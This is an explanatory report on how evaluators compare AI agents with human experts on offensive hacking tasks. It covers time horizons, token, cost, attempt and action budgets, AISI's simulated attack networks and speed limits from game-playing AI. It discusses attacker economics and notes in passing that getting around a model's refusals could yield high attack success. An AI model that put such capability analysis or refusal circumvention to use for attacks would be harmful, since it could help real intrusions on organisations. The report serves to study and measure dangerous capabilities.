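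Some first-solve times are too long because the clock starts when the organiser releases the challenge, so they include whatever the team did before turning to it. First-solve times are probably still too short overall, since each comes from the fastest of many strong teams, but a correction that suits one challenge may be wrong for the next.

An organiser's median would be closer to a typical team's time because it includes every team that solved the challenge, but it still leaves out the teams that tried and failed. If 1,000 teams attempt a challenge and 200 solve it, the median solver ranks about 100th, well above the middle of the field. The organiser must also measure time spent on the challenge. Hack The Box's median solve times, for instance, show when in the contest teams submitted flags, not how long they had worked on the challenge.

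Median times are also hard to get after a competition has ended. Peters hoped to collect submission times from old competition websites, but most of the pages were gone or inaccessible. He wrote to the researchers who made the hacking datasets he was using and got no reply.

When nobody has been timed completing a task, evaluators ask an expert to guess how long it would take. METR did this for 21 of its longer tasks, drawing on informal test runs and on similar tasks that people had completed. No contractor completed one contributor's task under test conditions. METR's main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if that number was higher. The contributor says that they reported honestly but is uneasy about the incentive. The estimates were certainly wrong in some way, because METR's data listed 18 hours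 for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard version.

Even a careful expert may estimate the time a task would take the wrong kind of person. The people who estimated times for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. METR's contractors took longer than estimated on the easiest of these bugs.

### From task times to a time horizon

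METR counts each attempt by an agent as a success or a failure, and repeats each task several times. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time for the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

P(success) is the predicted probability that the agent completes a given task. The human time for that task is t, which the evaluator fixes before looking at the agent's results. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, in the same units as t. The slope, β, determines how quickly P(success) falls as tasks get longer. The exponential function is written exp. The evaluator fits h and β separately to each agent's record of successes and failures.

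When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 minutes to 20 has the same effect on the agent's odds as going from 10 hours to 20.

If the logarithms are to base 2, β measures the effect of doubling the task's length. At β = 0.69 each doubling halves the odds of success, because exp(−0.69) is almost exactly one half. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 180 minutes, the model predicts the following:

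| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 90 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 180 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 360 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 720 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 45 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.54 to 0.69. Anyone comparing two published horizons should first check that they use the same success rate.

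How long a task takes people explains much of what makes it hard for a model, but far from all of it. An agent therefore doesn't have an even chance on every task whose length matches its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

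The t in the formula is always human time, not the model's running time. METR limits how long an agent may run, and an agent that reached the limit would fail, but speed within the limit makes no difference. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A three-hour horizon is therefore no evidence that a model can work unsupervised for three hours, or that it needs three hours to do damage.

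METR also doesn't count a job as long if it consists of many short, independent tasks. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. By the same reasoning, checking 10,000 computers for the same known flaw is a short task, however many hours it would take one person. In a long hacking task, as METR defines it, each step depends on what the attacker learned from earlier steps.

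### How cyber evaluators timed their tasks

Peters's study was a pilot, done in his spare time and at his own expense. He combined five sets of tasks, 552 in all, ranging from one-line commands to day-long hacking challenges. Only the 40 tasks from Cybench had times from real competitions, and these were the first-solve times of elite teams. Peters, a software engineer, estimated the times for nearly all the others himself, mostly with an AI model's help, and says he relied more heavily on the model as the tasks got longer. He used the Cybench times as reference points for the harder tasks, so the elite teams' times influenced his estimates for challenges those teams had never seen.

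Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes and that horizons had doubled about every five months since 2019. METR's horizon for software tasks at the time was around an hour. He suggests that elite teams' times could account for much of the gap, though hacking may also be harder for models because one wrong step can ruin an attack without any sign of what went wrong.

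The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had professional timings for more of its tasks, a little over a third. Its "narrow" suite consists of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, the longest of which is rated at 12 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, only six tasks last eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings for them. It does not use its larger simulated networks to calculate horizons because it has only two.

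AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. Horizons grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

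Peters went on to found Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which repeated the pilot on a larger scale. He had planned to pay professionals for time estimates and to reconcile these with first-solve times where those existed. On *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, the Manifund page for a grant that helped to pay for the work, he describes a study with ten security professionals and says they were paid about $10,000 in total. At $60 an hour, roughly an American penetration tester's pay, that would buy about 167 hours. The study covered 291 tasks, some of them presumably many hours long, so a good share of the longer times probably came from estimates.

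Lyptus's 2026 results show a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of roughly three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon was considerably longer with a larger token budget.

| Study | Source of human times | Horizon | Doubling time |
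|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | First-solve times for 40 of 552 tasks, estimates for nearly all the rest | 6 minutes at 50% (best models of mid-2025) | About 5 months since 2019 |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | Timed experts for a little over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Study with ten professionals, 291 tasks | About 3 hours at 50% (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex) | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 |

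### How timing errors affect the level and the trend

If every human time in a study is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time is unaffected. The formula depends only on the difference between log h and log t, which stays the same when h and t are scaled by the same factor. For example, if an evaluator used first-solve times throughout, and the winning teams were always five times as fast as an ordinary expert, the reported horizons would be a fifth of the correct length but the growth rate would be correct.

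The level of the time horizon matters for a policy that comes into force when models can do hacking tasks that take a person a day. If the horizon doubles every five months, an estimate that is ten times too short will reach that threshold about 17 months late.

The two studies that Peters worked on show how much measured horizons can differ between studies. The best models in the pilot had a horizon of six minutes, while models released eight to ten months later had a horizon of three hours in the Lyptus study. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, six minutes should have grown to only about 20. The remaining ninefold difference must come mainly from differences in method, including the estimates of how long people need, the choice of tasks and how much the models could do in each attempt.

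Errors in the time estimates distort the trend when they differ between short and long tasks. Weak models' horizons depend on the times for short tasks and strong models' horizons on the times for long tasks, so an error at either end changes the trend's slope. On SWE-bench Verified, where the estimates were too low for the easiest faults, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. They think the low estimates are a likely reason, because these made the early models look weaker than they were and the later improvement look faster.

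Leaving out people's failed attempts makes progress look slower, because it lowers the time estimates most for long tasks and so understates the horizons of the strongest models. Suppose the best model's measured horizon rises from 10 minutes to 160 in a year, which is four doublings, or one every three months. If the tasks rated at 160 minutes really take people 320, there were five doublings, or one every 2.4 months.

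Errors in the times for the shortest tasks may also explain part of the disagreement over growth since 2019. Peters's pilot and the Lyptus study both begin with GPT-2, but horizons double every five months in the pilot and every 9.8 months in the Lyptus study. Projecting the pilot's trend backwards from six minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of a few hundredths of a second, which is shorter than any task in the pilot. The Decoder reports Lyptus's figure for GPT-2 as 30 seconds. The doubling times since 2024 are more useful for judging current models because they don't depend on estimates of how long it takes to do very short tasks, such as typing a command.

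Random errors in the human times, with some too long and others too short, weaken the measured link between human time and success, so the fitted β comes out too low. The curve is then flatter, which may barely change the 50% horizon but makes the 80% horizon too short. Because AISI prefers the 80% horizon, its results are more sensitive to careless guesses than they would be with the 50% horizon.

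AISI checked whether its trend depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time. The pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a useful check on the models, but it doesn't test the task times, which are the same for every model. METR's software tasks provide better support because they have their own human timings. AISI calculated an 80% doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, again without Mythos Preview.

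As a more direct check, the contributor to METR's task set recalculated METR's trend without the tasks whose times were estimates, and the trend hardly changed. One likely reason is that most of those tasks were so hard that no model completed them, so it made little difference whether METR rated them at 10 hours or 18. The contributor warned that this would not hold for later models. In hacking it no longer does, since Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks. To measure how far its horizon extends beyond them, AISI would need new tasks and would need to know how long experts take to do them.

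## Matching tokens, money, attempts and actions

Eight hours is a fairly good measure of a person's effort on a hacking task but a poor one of an AI agent's, because what an agent gets done in that time depends on how fast the hardware runs the model, how many copies work at once and how much text each copy may process. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task that AISI estimates could take an expert about 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, took a median of 42.6 hours to break into one of AISI's simulated company networks, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

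Evaluators therefore often set other limits on agents, such as caps on tokens, cost, attempts or actions. People in the same tests seldom have such limits, so the evaluator has to decide how many tokens or commands to treat as equivalent to a person's working day, and no single conversion suits every purpose.

### Tokens

A token budget limits how much text, measured in word fragments called tokens, a model may process in one attempt. The nearest human equivalent is time to read and think. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares a tight token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. A model that fails may simply have run out of tokens.

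The size of a token budget alone is a poor guide to how generous it is, because two evaluators with the same cap may allow quite different amounts of work. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI count everything the model reads, writes and reasons through, and an agent typically rereads its earlier work each time it acts. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the agent's record, and the agent rereads the whole record at every step. After 70 steps the record is only 70,000 tokens long, but the agent has processed about 2.5 million. Evaluators can slow this growth by replacing the older part of the record with a summary, as McFadyen and colleagues did whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens.

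To calculate time horizons, AISI caps each attempt at its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens, which it says understates what the models can do. It keeps the cap so that it can compare models released at different times, and because recent models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on the sixth as well, so its earlier failures there were due to the cap rather than a lack of skill.

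A fixed token cap makes models comparable with one another but not with people. AISI gives its model the same 2.5 million tokens for a task that takes an expert 12 hours as for one that takes a few minutes. AISI also finds that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so a low cap can make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues warn that, as models improve, fixed-budget tests may increasingly understate what the best ones can do.

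The Lyptus study of hacking horizons suggests how much a larger token budget can extend a model's horizon. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. But an unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, describes the higher figure as coming from a rerun of only the tasks the model had failed. If that is right, some of the gain came from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens.

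If attempts were independent, the success curve from the previous section, with its β of 0.69, implies that rerunning the failures once with no extra tokens would raise a 3.1-hour horizon to about 7.5 hours. The real effect is probably smaller, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. The same summary lists no task longer than 6.8 hours, so a 10.5-hour horizon would also be an extrapolation beyond the tasks in the study. AISI's results make it plausible that more tokens helped, but Lyptus would need to rerun the successes too to measure how much.

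### Two simulated networks

Token budgets matter most on long tasks. AISI's longest tasks are its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing multi-step attacks. In one range, "The Last Ones", the attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company network of about 20 machines. AISI allows 100 million tokens per run. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that its performance was still improving at the token limit. A newer version of the model later finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

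AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of completed steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. If it kept gaining about six steps for each tenfold increase, it would need tens of billions of tokens to average all 32 steps. Mythos Preview sometimes completed all 32 within 100 million tokens, so on this cyber range a better model helped far more than a larger token budget.

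AISI has published two estimates of how long a human expert would take on The Last Ones, 14 hours in the abstract of that study and 20 hours in later posts. The steps vary a lot in length. The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which AISI equated with about six of the 14 hours (43%). Comparing a person and a model by steps completed would therefore make the model look further along than comparing them by hours of human work.

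In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and did not plant an attack route. The models started on a machine with network access but no login details. They had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from a research network protected by automated security software. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and there was no security team to respond.

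GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A fault in the set-up helped the models. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that it gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.

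The press accounts of Zero Energy compare the models with one another and give no measured or estimated human time. The results are therefore strong evidence that the newer models can do something GPT-5.6 Sol could not, but they don't show whether the models are better or faster than a professional. For a fair comparison, professionals timed on the range now would need the same accidental head start the models had.

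Even without a human time for comparison, the figures show that the choice of limit can determine whether a run counts as a success. If AISI had limited the models to eight hours, a person's working day, the median run of each Astra model would have counted as a failure. If it had instead limited spending to $480, what a penetration tester earns in that day at $60 an hour, both median runs would have counted as successes. Under the 2.5-million-token cap from the narrow tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have ended after about 3% of the tokens it needed.

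### Money

In a cost-matched comparison, the evaluator gives each side the same budget and compares what they achieve. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, which would pay for 2.8 hours of a penetration tester's time at $60 an hour. A person would be cheaper only if they broke into Zero Energy in less time than that, which seems unlikely on a network that took five months to build.

Matching by cost can give a very different result from matching by tokens, because token prices vary widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models that anyone can download and run. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run.

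Whether the 71 runs are better value depends on the task. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so DeepSeek was better value. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. If DeepSeek lacks the skill for a step, it will probably get stuck there on most of the 71 runs.

Comparisons with people should include the cost of failures. An agent that succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts needs an average of 1/p attempts per success. At $85 a run and a 30% success rate, each success costs $85 / 0.3, or about $283 on average. A penetration tester's time costs $1,200 for 20 hours and $840 for 14 hours. The agent looks cheaper either way, but the human figures assume that the person always succeeds and that AISI's estimates are right.

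The evaluator also has to decide whose costs to count. An employee's salary is less than a consultancy would charge for the same hours. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* says the Zero Energy costs are at public prices, which a criminal using a stolen account would not pay. Someone also has to set up the agent and perhaps watch it. Because prices change, a cost-matched result goes out of date even if neither side's ability changes. Evaluators should publish the tokens and hours along with the cost so readers can redo the comparison at new prices.

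### Attempts

An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt at a task has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. People usually get one attempt. If an evaluator compares the agent's best result from ten attempts with the only result of a person who also has a 30% chance, the success rates will be 97% and 30%. The evaluator may then conclude that the agent is far more skilled.

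The 97% figure holds only if every attempt at every task has an independent 30% chance of success. An agent may instead average 30% because it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven. Its success rate would still be 30% after ten attempts at each task. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rate for each task as well as the average.

Published scores often mix the two kinds of measure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on a different set of longer scenarios. Adding attempts can raise the first figure but never lower it, and doesn't systematically change the average, so readers can't use the two numbers to tell how much harder the scenarios were.

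Retries are realistic when an attacker can start again unnoticed and has time to do so. An evaluator can restore a practice network after each run, but a real company may lock the account or call in its security staff after a failed attack. AISI's report on Mythos Preview notes that the ranges used in its tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. The ten-attempt figure is the relevant one for an attacker trying the same method on ten similar companies, though a flaw missing from one may be missing from all. The first-attempt success rate is more useful for an attack on a single, closely monitored company.

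Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can recognise success. That is as easy in many real break-ins as in a capture-the-flag challenge, because the attacker can see whether a stolen password works. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in one run and tested most of their benchmarks both with and without telling the model whether each answer was right. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark they tested this way. Feedback made the most difference on a set of expert-knowledge questions and a set of software tasks, where the model could use it to guide further search.

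A fixed number of tokens can be used for one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the tokens between separate runs worked best for answering questions and worst for tasks such as software engineering, where the agent builds on its earlier work. Hacking a network is probably more like software engineering, since a new run starts without access to the machines the previous run took over. A person remembers the first day of work on the second, so a second day of human work is closer to a longer run than to a second attempt.

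Reporting the fastest run is another way to take the best of several attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* bases its headline on the fastest of the 12 Zero Energy runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. It would be fair to compare the five-hour figure with the fastest time among 12 professionals, but not with a typical professional's time.

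### The best agent against the best human

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, compared their agent with people on 54 hacking challenges. For each challenge, they used the best-performing person and the best-performing combination of model and agent design. They reported that the agent was 11 times as fast overall and cost 1/156 as much.

The two choices affect the ratio in opposite directions and would cancel out only by coincidence. Someone using CAI on a new challenge wouldn't know in advance which combination would do best, so the agent's times are better than a user should expect. In a separate test of 23 challenges with one simple agent design, the number solved ranged from 8 to 19 depending on the model. On the human side, the fastest person is quicker than a typical one, as with first-solve times.

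CAI could make at most 100 exchanges with its model on each challenge, while the people had no limit. A person also stepped in during some of CAI's runs, so the study didn't measure a fully autonomous system.

The human times are a bigger problem. The fastest person on each challenge supposedly took a total of 9 days 20 hours over the "very easy" challenges and 3 hours 5 minutes over the "insane" ones, the hardest level. There may have been more very easy challenges, but it is hard to believe they took days of work, so the times probably include sleep or other breaks. Three of the seven categories (reverse engineering, forensics and robotics) account for 88% of all the human time, and leaving them out changes the result considerably.

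| Challenges included | Best people, total time | CAI, total time | CAI's speed advantage | CAI's cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven categories | 355 hours | 31 hours | 11 times | 156 times |
| Without reverse engineering, forensics and robotics | 42 hours | 31 hours | 1.4 times | 20 times |

The overall ratio is a poor summary of how CAI compares with people, because it falls from 11 to 1.4 when those three categories are removed. CAI may really have been much faster in them, taking 23 minutes in total. On the challenges rated "hard" and "insane", it was slower than the best person.

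The cost advantage is more robust, although it depends on the same doubtful hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues valued every recorded hour of human time at $48.54 but counted only model usage as a cost for CAI. If a person at the same rate had supervised the agent for all 31 of its hours, the cost advantage across all seven categories would fall from 156 times to about 11.

### Actions

An action budget limits how many commands, tool calls or moves a participant may make in one attempt. Several cyber tests use one. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allows 150 steps for attacking a website and 500 for moving through an internal network after the first break-in, with a two-hour limit on each. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex capped each run at 1,000 tool calls.

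These caps stop an agent from running forever, but they are hard to apply to a person because the count depends on how an action is defined. In a made-up example, a human tester guesses the password to a practice website by typing 20 likely ones by hand. An agent writes a script that tries 1,000 passwords and runs it with a single command. The tester has used 20 actions whether the evaluator counts commands or login attempts, but the agent has used one action by the first count and 1,000 by the second. The agent therefore stays within a limit of 50 actions only if the evaluator counts commands.

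People can write scripts too, so the definition of an action also affects how one person compares with another. A cap on commands gives an advantage to whoever packs the most work into each command. For a test of danger, it is usually better to cap what reaches the target, such as login attempts or network requests, because a defender can detect and block these. Commands that an attacker runs on their own machine to analyse a stolen file don't alert anyone, so there is little reason to limit them unless the evaluator wants to measure effort.

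The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but it has an unusually precise rule for comparing the number of actions taken by AI systems and people. It consists of puzzle games without instructions, and an action is a move that affects the state of the game. Reasoning and tool calls inside the AI system don't count, however long they take. Ten members of the public try each game, and the baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by the middle-ranked person among those who completed it. As with METR's task times, the baseline excludes people who didn't finish.

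The score for a level is (h / a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system took. The score is capped a little above 100%. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. The benchmark's designers want to penalise systems that try options blindly, so they square the ratio to make wasted moves lower the score more. A low score may come from a system that solved every level with many wasted actions or from one that solved only a few levels, so a reader also needs the completion rate.

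An agent can need far fewer moves when a test does not count its thinking. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that writes Python search programs to plan a route, then carries out several moves at once. In one run through the public games, which are easier than the private ones, it completed 143 of 183 levels. On the levels it completed, its median number of actions was 0.77 times the human baseline, and in a second run 0.68 times. But the agent could search for a route by computer before moving, and people might also have made fewer moves if they had been given Python and an afternoon to plan.

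In the invented comparison near the start of this report, matching the number of commands favoured the person, because the agent relied on trying many things. In ARC-AGI-3 a similar rule can favour the agent, because it can plan without using up actions. An action budget can therefore help or hurt an agent. It measures how sparingly each side acts, which matters to an attacker when each action risks discovery but is largely irrelevant when nobody is watching.

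### Success at every budget

Whether AI agents or humans score higher can depend on how much time they get, which an evaluator who tests only one time budget can miss. RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the set of seven machine-learning research tasks that METR used in its eight-hour test. The best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

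In RE-Bench, the agents made quick progress and then gained little from extra time, while the people started slowly and kept improving. Any of the three time budgets would have looked reasonable on its own, but an evaluator who had tested only one would have reported a clear win for the agents, a near tie or a clear win for the people, depending on the budget. The models tested are long out of date, and current ones might stay ahead for much longer.

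McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of at one. A curve of success rate against budget shows what someone with little money could do at the low end and what a well-funded group could do at the high end. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, as it was for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the final score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

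Evaluators can work out from a run with a high limit whether the agent would have succeeded under a lower one, so they don't need a separate experiment for every point on the curve. *Beyond Success Rate* does this for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the Cybench hacking challenges. The model solved 86.4% with a budget of $2.10 and would have solved 76.1% with $0.80. The second figure assumes that the model would have worked the same way under the lower limit. An agent that is told its budget might skip a slow but thorough search, just as a person with one hour plans differently from a person with eight.

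An evaluator who records time, tokens, cost and actions together can draw several curves from the same runs. Older tests often recorded only one of these, so McFadyen and colleagues converted published limits on time or turns into tokens by measuring how many tokens their own agents had used when they reached each limit. The conversion is valid only for those agents, since a faster model would use more tokens in the same hour.

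A model's success rate can level off as its budget grows even if the model hasn't reached the limit of its ability. The agent may have reached a cap on turns that the evaluator forgot to raise, or the model may be refusing the task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of its attempts at the Cybench challenges and refused the other 90.6%, so it succeeded every time it agreed to try. A larger budget would not have helped, but an attacker who got around the refusals might have seen a very high success rate.

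Human results should be plotted as a curve too. The simplest curve shows the percentage of participants who have succeeded by each hour, counting everyone who took part, even those who never succeed. For the five experts in the previous section's example, it would rise to 20% after one hour and 40% after four, then stay there until the five-hour limit. The evaluator wouldn't have to guess how long the other three would have needed. With both curves, a reader can find the budget at which the agent first matches the experts' 40% success rate and judge whether that budget is realistic for an attacker.

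The human curve will probably cost more than the model curve. At the Opus price of $85 for 100 million tokens, five full-length attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost at most about $30,000 per model. METR's human timings cost more than $150,000. The published results for The Last Ones and Zero Energy include no human timings.

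## Speed limits and parallel work

An action budget caps the total number of actions an agent can take in an attempt, but the agent can still use them all in the first ten minutes. A speed limit controls the pace. The evaluator can cap the number of actions per minute or every few seconds, add a delay between what the agent sees and how it responds, or forbid the agent from running several copies of itself at once.

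The use of speed caps and delays comes from video games. In the late 2010s, programs began to beat professional players, and many observers thought the programs were winning because they reacted faster.

### Reaction delays

*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes fighting-game agents that reacted in 33 milliseconds, compared with over 200 for people, which was the main criticism of them. The researchers could still train fairly strong agents with a delay of two or four frames, but the agents got sharply worse at around six to ten frames (100 to 170 milliseconds, still faster than a person).

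*At Human Speed* (2018) found a similar drop in the same series of games and in several Atari games. But its agents could challenge world-class players at human-like reaction speeds once they learned to predict what the game would look like by the time a delayed action took effect. So the earlier collapse understated what a slowed agent could do. An evaluator who slows a system down should first give its developers a chance to adapt it.

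A delay also changes what a game tests. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a simplified fighting game for AI research, agents with no delay played by reaction alone. With longer delays they had to guess the opponent's next move, and with very long delays they played almost at random.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the five-a-side game Dota 2 in April 2019, had a built-in reaction delay. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the game runs at 30 steps a second, so a program could act every 33 milliseconds. OpenAI Five observed the game only on every fourth step, about every 133 milliseconds, and each action took effect at the next observation. Its reaction time therefore ranged from 133 milliseconds, for events just before an observation, to 267 milliseconds, for events just after one, with an average of 200. People take about 250 milliseconds to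 react in controlled experiments, and probably longer during a game. The delay was meant partly to make the contest fairer and partly to let OpenAI use its computers more efficiently.

People still complained when the system's average was close to the human one. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who noted that the agents still interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that looked impossible for people. A person may react in a fifth of a second when waiting for one signal, but not reliably while watching a whole battle. An article in Motherboard compared the system to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". Tournaments had already disqualified people for using programmable mice.

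In their analysis of fairness, Canaan and colleagues put reaction speed under "output fairness", along with precision, the choice of actions and the ways teammates communicate. They observe that contests between people often have explicit rules about physical differences, such as weight classes, but treat knowledge and the ability to calculate ahead as part of a player's skill. People praise a player who calculates further ahead, but may see the same ability in a machine as an unfair advantage. Hacking raises the same problem, because reading code quickly is considered a skill in a human tester and it isn't obvious that an agent's fast reading should be treated differently.

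### Average caps and short bursts

StarCraft II players build bases and command many units at once, and their speed is measured in actions per minute. In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and reacted after an average delay of 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days after publishing this, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated Wünsch's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

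According to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), AlphaStar's bursts of speed mattered a great deal. In the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar was slower both on average (180 actions a minute against 270) and in its busiest five seconds (495 against 615). But Komincz peaked early on, by switching back and forth between his workers and a building without giving them orders. AlphaStar peaked in the battle that probably decided the game, when fast actions were most useful.

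Korzekwa also examined 15 games between professionals. Their combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350 actions a minute, and he found no clear case above 400 to 450. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against Komincz. Korzekwa, who says he is no expert at the game, judged by eye which actions belonged to combat, so his limits are approximate. He also showed that a raw count can mean little. When he added pointless commands to his own play, his rate rose from 50 to 130 actions a minute, but he played about as well as before.

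DeepMind tightened the rules for the next version, limiting the program to 22 actions in any five seconds (DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post, October 2019). The short window matters more than the number because it left the program almost no actions to save for battles. A cap on the average over a ten-minute game would have let it keep saving them.

The game's own counter could still record one of these actions as up to three, so 22 actions in five seconds could in theory read as 792 a minute. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that actual peaks were well below those of human players.

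The first version could also see the whole map at once, except for areas out of sight of its own units and buildings. The new version had to move a camera as people do, and each camera move used up an action, so limiting its view also slowed it down. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It also chose in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to detect something unexpected.

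With these limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that no idea of fairness in such matches is universally accepted, and they set the conditions with professional players and the game's publisher. Wünsch said that playing AlphaStar felt "very fair", but he had helped to set the limits and is a co-author of the paper. Korzekwa provides more independent evidence. In games by anonymous players who appeared to be AlphaStar, he found peaks of only about 380 actions a minute, outside combat.

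When Vinyals and colleagues varied AlphaStar's speed limit in a smaller training experiment, lowering it made the system significantly worse, but raising it also made the system worse. They suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training perfecting fights instead of learning a wider range of strategies. If so, a speed limit during training can improve a system's choices, and the difference between its scores with and without a limit doesn't measure only the benefit of speed.

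### Equal time and equal actions

A hypothetical hacking test shows how to separate an agent's speed from the quality of its choices. A person and an agent each have eight hours to find 20 flags hidden in a practice network. The person takes two actions a minute, or 960 in all, while the agent takes 30 a minute, or 14,400 in all. To compare them at equal numbers of actions, the evaluator also checks how many flags the agent had found after 960 actions and, if the budget allows, lets the person continue to 14,400.

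| | After 960 actions | After 14,400 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 flags (8 hours) | 16 flags (120 hours) |
| Agent | 6 flags (32 minutes) | 14 flags (8 hours) |

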